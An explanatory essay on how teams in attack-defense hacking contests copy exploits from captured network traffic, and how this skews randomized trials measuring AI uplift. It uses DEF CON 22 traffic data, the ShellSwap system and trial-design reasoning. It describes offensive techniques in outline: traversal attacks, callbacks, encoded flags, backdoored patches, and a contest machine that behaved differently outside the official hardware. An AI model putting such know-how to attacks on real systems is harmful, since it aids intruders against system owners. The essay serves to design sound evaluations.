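# Exploits copied from network traffic in attack-defense trials of AI assistance

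## Attack-defense games and trials of AI help

An attack-defense game is a hacking contest in which each team defends its own copy of the same vulnerable programs and attacks the copies that other teams run. Students and security professionals have played such games for more than twenty years. The games also seem well suited to testing whether AI systems make people better attackers. A researcher gives some teams an AI system and compares their scores with those of teams without one. Because teams can copy attacks from one another, the scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

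Suppose three teams are playing and only Team A has the AI system. Team A finds a bug in a program that all three teams run, writes an attack that uses it, and sends the attack to both rivals. Team B records everything that reaches its machine. One of its members spots the attack in the recording and sends the same bytes to Team C, where they work because Team C's program has the same bug. Team A and Team B now both score against Team C, although only Team A found the bug.

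The teams are invented, but such episodes are ordinary. In SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player whose team came eighth of twelve in the most prestigious of these contests recalls a program that required knowledge of audio modulation. Nobody on the team knew enough to write an attack quickly, so they scored points by replaying one they had captured, as many other teams did.

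### The rules of the game

Before the game starts, the organizers prepare a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) and install several deliberately flawed programs on it, which players call services. Every team gets an identical copy of the machine and has to keep it running. *To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), a look back on twenty years of a student team in Berlin, reports that a game usually has around eight services and lasts around eight hours.

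Each service holds a flag, a secret string that outsiders should not be able to read. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets them read it, and an exploit is the input or code that uses the flaw, here to make the service reveal its flag. A team that steals a flag earns points by sending it to the organizers' server. The organizers put new flags into every service at regular intervals, called rounds or ticks, so a single break-in earns points only once. A team with a working exploit therefore writes a script that runs it against every other team in every round.

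Doupé, Egele and colleagues, in *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* (2011), describe a flag as proof that a team was able to compromise a specific service at a certain time. The contest they ran in 2010 had a different design but used flags for the same purpose, and each flag expired after five minutes. A flag encoded the service it belonged to and when it was created, but not where the team that captured it got the exploit.

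Defense consists mostly of patching, which means changing a service to remove a vulnerability. The safest patch would be to switch the service off, so the rules have to discourage that. Organizers run availability checks, in which their software uses each service as a legitimate user would, and a team loses points when its service fails. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in Las Vegas between seven machines with no human players, a repair that blocked an attack but broke the program could also lower a machine's score (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*).

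Teams also rely on packet captures, which are recordings of network traffic, to learn how others are attacking them. According to the Order of the Overflow, which ran the DEF CON contest from 2018 to 2021, competitors traditionally searched their traffic for attacks and patched the flaws that the attacks revealed. Software now does much of the searching. The tool that the SRLabs player's team used labels any connection through which one of the team's own flags has left the machine. In the recording of that connection, a defender can find both the flaw to patch and a working exploit.

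Scoring varies by contest. Under the rules in Order of the Overflow's *dc ctf 2021 finals* (2021), a team earned one attack point for each ordinary stolen flag and one defense point for each round in which an attack on a service succeeded against another team but not against it. Attack and defense each counted for 35 percent of the total, measured against the best team in each category, and a separate type of challenge counted for the other 30 percent. In a game of twelve teams, an exploit that worked on every opponent would earn eleven attack points per round from one service, whether it was original or copied.

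The design with identical copies dates from 2002, when DEF CON adopted it. Before that, according to Doupé and colleagues, all players attacked one common machine, and the first to break a service took its points. Puzzle-style contests, which players call Jeopardy, have since become more common. The organizers publish a list of separate tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and teams usually have 24 to 48 hours to work through them. Players can still cheat by sharing answers, but the targets belong to the organizers, so a team never receives an opponent's exploit on a machine where it could record it.

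### How a trial of AI help works

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that leading AI organizations define the word in contradictory ways, and that it suggests improvement even though the effect of access may be zero or negative. The method for measuring uplift is more settled. A researcher recruits teams, randomly chooses which of them get the AI system, sets every team the same task and records the same outcome for each. The estimated uplift is the average outcome of the assisted teams minus that of the unassisted teams.

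The lottery addresses confounding. A confounder is, loosely, anything other than the AI system that differs between the groups and also affects how well they do, most obviously skill. In a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, and Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* notes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Comparing teams with and without agents in that contest would mix the effect of the agents with the skill of the people who chose to use them. A lottery gives strong and weak teams the same chance of getting the AI system, so the remaining differences are due to luck, which matters less as the number of teams grows.

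A simple comparison of averages also assumes that no team's outcome depends on another team's assignment, which the lottery cannot guarantee. To state this assumption exactly, statisticians write a team's outcome as a function of every team's assignment, listed here in the order A, B, C, with 1 for assisted and 0 for unassisted. Y_B(1, 0, 0) is the score Team B would get if only Team A had the AI system, and Y_B(0, 0, 0) is the score it would get if no team had it. Under the assumption, these two scores are equal, since Team B is unassisted in both. A trial has interference when one participant's treatment changes another's outcome.

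In the opening example, the two numbers differ. If Team A would have missed the bug without the AI system, Team B would have had no exploit to record and send to Team C. In that case, the AI system raised Team B's score even though Team B never used it, and lowered the score of Team C, which lost flags to two attackers. The unassisted teams were meant to show what people achieve without AI help, but their scores were affected by a rival's use of it.

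Attack-defense games would have some interference even if nobody copied exploits. A strong attacker takes flags from other teams, a team that patches early denies points to everyone else, and under the 2021 DEF CON rules a team's defense points depended on other teams being hit. Replay, the reuse of an exploit taken from captured traffic, adds an unusual kind of interference because it gives one team's discovery to another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists interference among the threats to a trial and says that earlier guidance neglected it. Its discussion focuses more on people in the comparison group who get access to the AI model without permission. In an attack-defense game, an exploit that Team A developed with the model can reach other teams over the network even if only Team A has access to the model.

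Replay separately damages the outcome measure. A researcher who counts captured flags to learn who can find vulnerabilities is using flags as a stand-in for own discovery, meaning that a team found the flaw and built a working exploit without having received another team's exploit for it. Because teams can also capture flags through replay, the count lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't capture the ability it stands for. This would be true even if no team used AI. For example, anyone reading the 2025 DEF CON scoreboard would have counted the SRLabs player's team among those that had solved the audio problem.

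Either fault can occur without the other. If a researcher only wants to know which teams end up with flags, by whatever means, the flag count is a sound measure and interference is the only problem. In a game where no team has AI, no treatment can spill over, but the flag count still overstates how many teams discovered an exploit themselves. A trial that uses flags to measure the effect of AI on discovery has both faults.

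Random assignment addresses confounding, but it does not prevent copying, because teams are assigned before the game begins and copy exploits during play. People often say that copying "confounds" such a trial, which is mostly harmless as shorthand but suggests the wrong remedy if taken literally. Recruiting more teams does not solve the problem either, since a larger trial of the same design only gives a more precise estimate of a quantity that nobody meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" for an effect on a badly chosen outcome, and the description also fits this estimate.

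### Why evaluators want live opponents

Puzzle-style contests avoid all of this, but AI agents have become very good at puzzles, which is the main reason for the interest in attack-defense games. Shapira reports that at BSidesSF 2026, 16 of 688 teams finished on the maximum score, and first place went to a team whose agents had solved all 52 tasks. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) notes that speed decides such ties, which in practice favors whoever can pay for more agents. Fixed collections of tasks have the same problem. Meta reported that its model solved 92.9 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, with one attempt at each. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argues that AI has made results depend less on skill, so that a leaderboard now separates only the very best players from the rest.

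In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) make the most forceful case for changing formats. They entered their agent in five puzzle-style contests during 2025 and won one outright, with 41 of 45 flags and a $50,000 prize. They concluded that such contests are "a solved game" for a well-built agent, and that a contest no longer measures security talent if a cheap agent can win it. They want evaluators to move to attack-defense games, where opponents react and a team has to keep its services running while it attacks. They think these games test adaptive reasoning and resilience, which they describe as uniquely human "for now".

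They all work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the agent, so their claims should be discounted somewhat. "Solved" also overstates their own results. The agent finished 21st in one contest and 859th of 8,129 in another, where its operators stopped it after three of the 72 hours. Include Security judged in April 2026 that agents working alone still could not solve most tasks at the hardest contests, and in the Hack The Box event that summer the best human team solved more than the best AI team. Such judgments go out of date quickly. The larger gap in the argument is that all five contests were puzzle-style. The results are decent evidence that puzzles no longer distinguish between strong agents, but they don't show whether attack-defense games would do better.

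Attack-defense games may suit these trials because their scores have no fixed ceiling. A list of puzzles has a top score, and once assisted teams reach it, a trial can no longer measure how much the AI system helped. In an attack-defense game, better opponents make the game harder. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, starts from a similar complaint, that benchmark scores above 80 percent come from agents working alone, and then turns to 466 matches between agents. However, this dependence on opponents is also a problem for a trial of uplift, because the trial's calculations assume that a team's score does not depend on what the other teams do.

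Open contests will not provide the unassisted comparison group either. Schneider and colleagues think that a team without AI now has almost no chance of winning, which gives every serious team a reason to use it. A few organizers forbid it, including those of LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, who explain their reasons in *The no-LLM policy*. A trial would have to forbid some teams from using AI and enforce the ban.

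The more detailed accounts of AI in live contests in 2026 come from events that only resemble attack-defense games. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) describes a regional final in March from the attackers' side. A team of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same systems as the student teams and was scored and ranked like them. The attackers also used AI agents. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) covers the national collegiate final in April, where ten student teams faced a group of veterans who played the hackers. In both events the attackers were a separate team, so a student team that recorded an attack could learn from it but could not use it against a rival.

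The clearest example at DEF CON itself is a year older and comes from a side event. In 2025 the team Blue Water won a knockout tournament of one-on-one puzzle duels with the help of an agent that, by the SRLabs player's count, solved three challenges on its own over five matches. Blue Water went on to win the main contest in August 2026. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team, published an account of that victory that does not mention AI. The account describes a new rule that let a team win back part of the points for a stolen flag by recovering the flag from its recorded traffic. One of the university's doctoral students built and maintained a service to do this. The rule gives teams a reason to search their recorded traffic closely, where they will also come across the exploits that took the flags.

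## How teams copy exploits from traffic, and how often

Searching recorded traffic for stolen flags makes an attack much easier to copy. The exploit is usually in the same connection as the flag, in data the attacker sent shortly before the service returned the flag.

In *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis*, Jeffxx describes this routine as a player for hitcon, the Taiwanese team that came second in the 2014 DEF CON final (DEF CON 22). Every 15 minutes the organizers put a new packet capture on a server for each team to download. Hitcon kept a list of its expired flags and the times at which flags had leaked, searched its outbound traffic for those flags, and then analyzed the attacks it found.

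An attacker can make this search harder. Some exploits make the victim's machine open a second connection, known as a callback, and send the flag through that, so the defender has to work out which of many earlier connections carried the exploit. Others install a small program that keeps sending flags after the attacker disconnects. An attacker can also encode the flag before sending it, so that a search for the original string finds nothing.

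Besides searching traffic for flags, competitors can find exploits by replaying it. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between machines, each competitor effectively received a direct feed of the traffic to its server. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, explains that a well-instrumented machine could replay that traffic against its own copy of a program and detect which connections were successful attacks. Copying therefore needed no human judgment, which also made it possible to fool. A competitor called Rubeus checked its processor type and behaved differently outside the contest's hardware. It also set out a decoy for copiers, and Wiens recalls that rivals fell for it several times.

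### What a copier has to understand

The easiest form of replay is to send the recorded bytes unchanged to another team. The copier has to find the right connection and change the address, but doesn't need to understand the flaw. Jeffxx uses the label "easy replay" for an attack on wdub, a web server in the 2014 final. The attack was a directory traversal, a request for a file whose path leads outside the folder the server should be limited to. The same request worked on any team that had not patched.

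Often the recorded bytes need some editing before they can be reused. In the same final, the Korean team raon_asrt left a short script on machines it had broken into. Every minute, the script sent the current flag to one of the team's computers. Anyone who captured the command that installed the script and resent it unchanged would have been collecting flags for raon_asrt. To receive the flags themselves, copiers had to recognize the address in the command and replace it with their own. That takes some knowledge of what the parts of an exploit do, but not of why the service is vulnerable.

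To copy other exploits, a team has to change more than the target address. At an Italian contest in 2026, the organizers announced in each round which account on each team's machine held the flag. One service accepted a login cookie that anyone could compute from the account number. Replaying a recorded cookie against another team opened the wrong account, so a team copying the exploit had to notice that the cookie depended on the account number and work out how to compute it.

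In the most involved form of copying, a team learns about the bug from a rival's exploit and writes its own attack. At DEF CON in 2025, the SRLabs player's team had resent a captured attack on the audio service without understanding it. The team got much further with the service's second stage, which simulated a laptop that recorded songs onto a hard disk. By reading the program, the players soon found a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. But they could not trigger the flaw until they tried a sound file captured from another team.

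They did the rest themselves, making the program reveal an address inside a system library, using it to locate other functions, and taking control of the program to open a command shell. They learned only after the contest why the captured file had worked. Certain sounds make a real hard disk stop writing to protect itself, and the simulated disk released its memory after at least 16 failed writes. The player doubts that every team using the flaw understood this.

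An exploit like this is hard to classify as either found or copied. The team identified the flaw and built a difficult attack on it, but it had a rival's working exploit before its own worked. The exploit therefore does not count as the team's own discovery under the definition given earlier, although the player's account contains far more evidence of skill than a plain replay would.

A team can also learn about a bug without losing a flag. A failed attack may still show which part of the program the attacker was targeting. At DEF CON in 2025, every team's patches were public, and a patch shows where the flaw is. Learning from a patch leaves no trace in the game traffic. According to SRLabs, some teams hid backdoors in their patches to catch rivals who installed those patches.

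Understanding an exploit matters more as a game goes on, because defenders respond. Jeffxx reports that many teams in 2014 filtered out suspicious words instead of repairing their services. Those filters would have stopped a team that could only resend recorded traffic. The winning team, ppp, disguised the words with different encodings. It also combined two flaws, using its exploit for another service to give wdub's flag file an alias and then fetching the file under that name.

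### Software that adapts a captured exploit

*Your Exploit is Mine*, a 2017 paper by Bao, Wang and colleagues, showed that software could do much of the adapting. Their system, ShellSwap, handled exploits that take control of a running program and make it execute the attacker's code, known as shellcode. A copier wants to keep the part that takes control and replace the shellcode, for example with code that sends the flag somewhere else.

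Simply pasting the new code over the old often fails. The program may overwrite part of the new code before running it. In Bao and colleagues' example, the program changes some of its memory after receiving the input, which destroys the end of a 26-byte replacement. The new code can also divert the program before the attacker gains control. A loop in the same example runs until it meets a zero byte, so a replacement whose second byte is zero ends the loop almost at once, and the program may never reach the point where the exploit takes over.

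ShellSwap ran the original exploit in isolation and recorded the conditions the input had to meet for the attack to succeed. It then searched for an input that met them and carried the new code. If none existed, it tried rearranging the code in memory or changing the path the program took.

Bao and colleagues tested ShellSwap on 20 exploits for 11 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, each with five pieces of replacement code. It produced a working exploit in 88 of the 100 cases, against 31 for an earlier method that they rebuilt for comparison. In 57 of the 88, ShellSwap did not need to change the program's path and took about 20 seconds on average. The other 31 of the 88 took more than two and a half hours each on average. In a contest with five-minute rounds, a team would have missed about 31 rounds of flags while waiting for one of these.

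The system also required exploits that worked every time someone resent them, which ruled out services that begin each conversation with a fresh random number and expect it back. It could not handle exploits that must first extract a memory address from the target, as the attack built by the SRLabs player's team in 2025 does. The wdub attack contained no shellcode and did not need such a tool.

AI agents can now do at least some of the same work. Shapira describes agents that choose tools, run them and interpret the output on their own, including tshark, a standard program for analyzing packet captures. Those agents work in puzzle contests, where the organizers hand out captures as evidence. In October 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied agents that attacked and defended at the same time in attack-defense games, but they asked whether the agents were better at attack or defense,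 not how often they copied exploits.

Neither source establishes how much AI speeds up copying in a live game. But an agent that can read a capture, inspect a program, and write and test a script has the skills for every kind of replay described above. A trial designer would be wise to assume that AI assistance may make teams faster at copying exploits as well as better at finding them.

### The record of DEF CON 22

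It is harder to tell how often teams copy exploits than how they do it, because a copied attack can look just like an original. The 2014 final is useful for studying this because the organizers published 285 gigabytes of recorded traffic and a database of the flags teams submitted. In *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Yam (2016) used both to reconstruct what the teams had done.

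Twenty teams played 272 five-minute rounds over three days. Each defended four services on the network: eliza, a text-based simulation of an economy in space; wdub, a web server; justify, a program that solves systems of constraints; and imap, a mail server. A fifth service ran over radio and is not in the recordings. Only one team broke it, in the last round.

Yam began with the stolen flags, as a player would. The database contained only every second character of each flag and a fingerprint of the whole flag. Yam searched the traffic for strings that matched the known characters, checked each candidate against the fingerprint, and traced the confirmed flags back to the exploits that had stolen them.

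Teams handed in 17,689 stolen flags, and the search found about 89 percent of them in the traffic, either in plain text or in Base64, a common encoding that anyone can reverse. A victim could therefore have detected most thefts with a simple search. Two teams, hitcon and reckless, accounted for nearly three quarters of the flags the search didn't find. Victims also had many chances to detect an attack. With 19 opponents and four services, a team needed at most 76 successful attacks in a round, but ppp averaged about 310 in the rounds in which it scored.

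Yam had expected teams to hide their exploits more than they did, and found little sign that hiding them helped. The share of a team's stolen flags that were visible in the traffic correlated only weakly with its final rank (0.21). Yam suggests that hiding an exploit is pointless unless every team does it, because a copier who cannot read one team's attack will copy another's. With only 20 teams, though, such a weak correlation is poor evidence either way.

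To find out which teams had used the same exploit, Yam took each team's first successful exploit for each service and compared every pair. A strict count of differences would have been misleading, since extra line breaks can change the bytes of an exploit without changing what it does. Yam instead used dynamic time warping, a method for comparing signals that run at different speeds. It pairs up the bytes of two sequences in order, allows one byte to pair with several, and finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. Longer exploits naturally produce larger totals, so Yam divided by a typical length:

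distance between two exploits = time-warping distance ÷ median length of the exploits for that service

For eliza, a cluster of exploit pairs had distances of up to about 0.02, followed by a gap, and Yam treated the two exploits in each of these pairs as the same variant. The method failed on imap, where the exploit text changed between uses, so Yam sorted those exploits by hand by their sequence of mail commands.

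The table below combines the resulting groups with the round in which each team first scored on the service.

| Service and variant | Teams | First to score (round) | Next to score (round) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| eliza A | 15 | raon_asrt (36) | blue-lotus (43) |
| eliza B | 4 | hitcon (32) | mmibh (66) |
| wdub A | 16 | hitcon (54) | ppp (60) |
| wdub B | 2 | gallopsled (226) | binja (244) |
| wdub C | 2 | penthackon (66) | shellphish (238) |
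| justify A | 10 | ppp (155) | mslc (161) |
| justify B | 2 | raon_asrt (166) | routards (243) |
| justify C | 2 | stratum (206) | binja (228) |
| justify D | 2 | gallopsled (225) | team9447 (246) |
| imap A | 9 | hitcon (93) | ppp, blue-lotus, stratum (113) |
| imap B | 4 | raon_asrt (110) | shellphish (113) |

The 68 first exploits fall into 11 variants. (Yam's text mentions three variants for justify, but the thesis lists the teams under four, and this count uses four.) Each variant had a first user, so at most 57 of the 68 exploits, or 84 percent, could be copies of another exploit of the same variant.

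The count is an upper limit only for copies that still resemble the original. A team that studied a rival's attack and then wrote a different one would appear in the table as the source of a new variant. Gallopsled, for instance, was the first to use wdub variant B, in round 226, when 17 other teams had been able to attack wdub since round 87 or earlier. It may have found the exploit independently, but it had had most of the contest to learn from other teams' attempts. The count also excludes anything a team did on a service after its first success. Yam found that both strong and weak teams went on to adopt rivals' exploits during the game.

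However, the number of copies among the 68 may be far below 57, because teams that find the same flaw can independently write the same exploit. They all attack the same program, and the flaw determines much of the input. This is especially plausible for wdub, since there are only so many ways to write a request that reaches files outside a folder. Some of the 16 teams with variant A could have typed nearly the same line without seeing another team's.

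Ordinary copying is hard to believe in three cases. Binja's first exploits for wdub and justify, and stratum's first exploit for imap, matched variants that a rival was already using. But no team ever scored with a flag from these teams' own copies of those services, so searching their outbound traffic for stolen flags should have found nothing. The two teams may have learned from failed attacks or received help from another team. They may also have found the flaws themselves, in which case the matches are coincidences of the kind just described.

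### What the scoring times can settle

The scoring times do not lower the ceiling of 57, because every later team had time to receive a recording of the earlier attack. In every group, the second team scored at least three rounds after the first. Three rounds last 15 minutes, and new captures arrived every 15 minutes.

The timing of first scores on wdub suggests that teams probably copied the exploit. Hitcon first scored in round 54 and ppp in round 60. Eight more teams then scored for the first time in round 63, all with the same variant. If the captures released between rounds 60 and 63 contained the attack, the eight teams would have received it at about the same time and could have used it immediately, since it needed no editing. It would be quite a coincidence if eight teams had independently found the flaw more than five hours into the game and all started scoring with it within the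 same five minutes.

On imap, a shared start is weaker evidence of copying. Four teams first scored there in round 113, but ppp, blue-lotus and stratum used variant A while shellphish used variant B, so they can't all have resent the same recording. They may still have copied two different ones, because hitcon had been using variant A since round 93 and raon_asrt had started using variant B in round 110. That would explain shellphish's timing quite well, but not why the other three waited 20 rounds and then started together.

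A break for the night might explain the scoring times. Yam places rounds 91 and 92 near the end of the first day. Four teams' imap services also stopped losing flags for good in round 112 or 113, which suggests that several teams installed patches at about the same time. If play stopped for the night shortly before then, teams would have come back in the morning with patches and exploits prepared overnight. Some may have spent the night looking for the flaw and others studying hitcon's attack, but the scoring times would look the same either way.

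The times are more useful for checking which teams could have been the source of an exploit. Yam says the other teams most likely captured eliza variant A from ppp. But by the thesis's own figures, ppp first scored on eliza in round 51, after four other teams with that variant: raon_asrt (round 36), blue-lotus (43), codered (44) and mslc (46). Yam sorted all the other teams' exploits by comparing them with ppp's, because ppp won and had an exploit for every service, and this may be why ppp looked like the source. The player's account also suggests a source other than ppp. Jeffxx credits hitcon and "korea" with eliza exploits that were hard to replay, and raon_asrt was one of three Korean teams in the final.

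The team raon_asrt is only the earliest known to have scored with variant A. Yam did not trace how exploits passed between teams, so a later user may have copied from the discoverer or from another copier. An attack's source address does not always identify the attacker, since Jeffxx reports that ppp had built software to launch attacks through weaker teams' machines. A victim would have recorded the weaker team's address and might have credited the wrong team.

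### What players say about copying

Players tend to describe copying as routine. Bao and colleagues quote the team Shellphish as saying that most teams attacked mainly by stealing and replaying exploits, and that it thought a majority of its own flags at the previous DEF CON had come from stolen exploits. The quotation may refer to a year after 2014, but the team's 2014 results are consistent with it. Shellphish broke all four networked services that year, and its first exploit for each was of a variant that another team had used earlier.

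Shellphish's estimate refers to flags, whereas the figure of 57 refers to first exploits, and the two measures can differ widely. A team that copies one exploit and runs it against 19 opponents for 50 rounds could take up to 950 flags. If it also finds one flaw of its own late in the game, half of its exploits are original but nearly all of its flags come from the copy. Shellphish's estimate is therefore more worrying for a trial that counts flags, although it is one team's impression and nobody has checked it against the traffic.

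Strong teams copied as well. According to Bao and colleagues, ppp said that inspecting network traffic for new vulnerabilities had helped it win the DEF CON contest in 2013 and 2014. Jeffxx's advice on how to win is to write exploits that are hard to replay, and to find and replay everyone else's quickly. The slides give wdub and imap as examples of replaying, which is a little odd because hitcon was the first team to score on both. Jeffxx may have been thinking of what rivals did, or of the new variants that appeared later in the game.

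In the same slides, Jeffxx lists ppp's justify exploit among those that were hard to replay, but Yam grouped the first justify exploits of nine other teams under the same variant. Mslc scored with that variant 30 minutes after ppp, and hitcon five minutes after that. Perhaps the exploit was easier to copy than it seemed to hitcon, or perhaps some of the nine teams were already close to the same solution.

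How much a team copies probably also depends on how hard the services are. The SRLabs player describes the 2025 DEF CON final as heavy on reverse engineering. One program contained more than ten challenges in three megabytes of machine code, without the names that help a reader navigate it. When a service requires days of study or specialist knowledge, waiting to copy another team's exploit is sensible.

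At the Italian contest in 2026, by contrast, players could read the source code of most services. One team led a field of about 84 for much of the day. It ran the same kind of traffic-analysis software as the DEF CON players, but it credits its exploits for all four services mainly to reading the code carefully.

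## Deciding which ability the trial should measure

The Italian team found its exploits by reading code, while the DEF CON team replayed an audio attack it didn't understand, and both earned points for stolen flags. Whether a trial should treat them equally depends on what the researcher wants to know. An attack-defense game draws on at least four abilities: finding a vulnerability, building an exploit for it, copying an opponent's exploit, and performing well as a team overall. AI help could improve one of these without changing the others.

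The choice depends on how the trial defines "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts two definitions. RAND, an American research organization, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. If AI helps teams copy exploits faster during a game, that is uplift under RAND's definition, but it matters under the institute's only if real attackers would also have exploits to copy.

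### How to score each ability

Flags are a poor measure of how well a team finds vulnerabilities, because a team can find a flaw and fail to exploit it. The SRLabs player's team had found a flaw in the simulated laptop but could not exploit it until they tried a captured sound file. To measure this ability, a researcher can ask each team to send the organizers a sealed report on each flaw it finds, naming the faulty code and explaining what an attacker could do with it. The report counts if it arrives before any rival's exploit for that flaw has reached the team.

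The organizers can grade such reports properly only if they know which flaws the services contain. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lacked this information in their October 2025 study of AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, because the contest platform did not list the vulnerabilities. When an agent failed to break in, the researchers sometimes could not tell whether it had missed the flaw, botched the attack, met a good defense or done nothing. Patches are a poor substitute for reports because a team can block an attack without understanding the flaw, or install a rival's patch.

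To measure exploit building, the organizers can run each team's exploit against an unpatched copy of the service that no team controls. If they tested it on live opponents, the result would also depend on how quickly other teams patch. To separate building from finding, the organizers can describe the flaw to every team at the start and time how long each takes to exploit it. To measure both abilities together, a researcher should leave out the description and count own discoveries, as defined earlier.

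Copying, unlike discovery, should be timed from when a working exploit for a service first appears in traffic the team can read until the team first uses that exploit successfully. Counting copied exploits would make the best discoverers look like the worst copiers, because teams don't need to copy an exploit for a service they have already broken. It would also count against teams that nobody has attacked, since they have nothing to copy. A cleaner test would give every team the same recording and a fresh target at the same moment. The recordings should vary in difficulty, from a web request that works unchanged to an attack that must first extract a memory address from its target.

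The contest's own score is a reasonable outcome for a trial of overall performance, since teams earn it by attacking, patching, keeping services running and choosing what to work on. But a researcher who uses that score also accepts the organizers' judgment of how much each of these should count. The 2021 DEF CON rules gave attack and defense equal weight, and a different split could reverse the order of two teams.

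### One log, four answers

Suppose twelve teams play for 60 rounds and file sealed reports when they find flaws. Team D has the AI system and Team E does not. Team E reports a flaw in a shop service in round 10 and has a working exploit by round 21. From then on it steals flags from only four opponents each round, because the other opponents' services filter out suspicious words.

Team D records Team E's first attack. With the AI system's help, Team D disguises the exploit to get past the filters, and from round 23 it steals flags from eight opponents every round. Team D also reports flaws in two other services, in rounds 15 and 30, but never manages to exploit either.

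| Ability | Outcome | Team D (assisted) | Team E (unassisted) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Finding a vulnerability | Flaws reported before a rival's exploit arrived | 2 | 1 |
| Building an exploit | Services broken through own discovery | 0 | 1 |
| Copying an exploit | Rounds from exposure to first use | 2 | nothing to copy |
| Overall performance | Flags stolen (standing in for the full score) | 304 | 160 |

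Team D found more flaws and stole nearly twice as many flags, but only Team E discovered and built its own exploit. Each team scored on one service, so they tied on that measure. Two teams are far too few to show what effect the AI system had, but even in a trial with hundreds of teams, the same pattern would give different answers depending on which of these four measures was used.

Team E's cell in the copying row is blank because the team had no opportunity to copy an exploit. A researcher who entered a zero or a very long time there would wrongly record the team as lacking skill at copying.

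### Whether replay counts as capability

Some people would object to removing replay from a trial as noise. They would argue that real attackers also learn from one another's attacks, and that a trial without replay would understate what AI adds. If an AI system helps people mainly by reading captured traffic quickly, a trial that hides the traffic could find almost no effect.

The best-known real case involves an espionage group that the security company Symantec calls Buckeye. In 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye had been using a version of a backdoor made by the Equation Group, which is widely thought to be part of the US National Security Agency. Buckeye's attacks with the backdoor began in March 2016, over a year before the original tool leaked to the public. Symantec thought the evidence best supported the explanation that Buckeye had built its version from traffic it captured during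 an Equation Group attack, but it could not rule out theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider.

If Symantec is right, Buckeye took exploits from network traffic and reused them in real attacks, much as DEF CON players reuse them in the competition. Its delivery tool also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about, so the group seems to have combined what it captured with its own work.

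AI agents may make this kind of reuse easier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI model took advantage of another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. It also warns that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The later model benefited from what the earlier one had left behind rather than from recorded traffic, so this is not quite replay, but it suggests that an agent can pick up someone else's attack partway through.

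The argument for excluding replay starts from the purpose of most trials, which is to find out whether AI lets people carry out attacks that they could not have carried out before. The AI Security Institute, for example, commissioned the randomized trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* to learn what AI adds for lower-skilled attackers. When such an attacker finds an unfamiliar program at a target company, they normally cannot copy a working exploit for it from a skilled rival's traffic.

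In an attack-defense game, skilled rivals send each other exploits more or less all day, and each team can copy them from its network traffic. Few criminals have skilled rivals attacking them like this. Buckeye may have, but it was a capable espionage group and apparently came across tools from one of the most sophisticated attackers in the world. Attackers also get exploits from leaks and public write-ups, probably much more often than from captured traffic. A trial can represent this by giving every team the write-up, without letting teams copy one another's exploits.

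Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different quantities. Copying is a real ability, and AI help may well improve it. How much that matters outside the game depends on how often real attackers capture an exploit they can copy. Suppose AI help raises the share of teams able to reuse a captured exploit from 40 to 80 percent. In a game where every team captures one, the share of teams that break the service by copying rises by 40 percentage points. If only one real attacker in twenty captures a usable exploit, the same improvement adds two successful attackers per hundred.

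The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration, and no contest could supply the true one, because the organizers decide who can attack whom and who can read the traffic. A trial can measure how much AI assistance improves copying when there is an exploit to copy, but the estimate of how often that happens must come from elsewhere. A flag count combines the two and uses the frequency that occurred in the game.

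### Matching the ability to the decision

An AI developer deciding how widely to release a model, and with which safeguards, usually needs to know whether it helps people find flaws and build exploits themselves. The worry is that people will break into systems that would otherwise have been safe from them, and copying an exploit already in circulation is weak evidence that they could. Recording finding and building separately is still worthwhile, because a model that helps people find flaws but not exploit them is also useful to those who repair software, and the developer might want to restrict it less.

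Someone setting deadlines for installing security updates, by contrast, needs to know how quickly attackers can build an exploit once a published patch has revealed the flaw. The version of the trial that describes the flaw to every team fits this decision well. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems with AI help, or will be able to very soon. If so, novices may start exploiting a flaw soon after its patch is published.

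The trial should measure copying if its results are meant for people who respond to attacks. Once a new exploit has hit one organization, they have to decide how urgently to warn others. The time from exposure to successful reuse, with and without AI help, would give them some idea of how fast a captured exploit might spread. Overall performance matters most to a security team deciding whether to adopt an AI system, because the team cares about the result regardless of who came up with the ideas. The team should first check that the contest's scoring weights resemble its own priorities.

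A trial about misuse should therefore use the exploits participants discover themselves as its main outcome and copied exploits as a separate one. Discarding the copied exploits would lose useful information, and adding them to the discoveries would produce a total that is hard to apply to any of these decisions.

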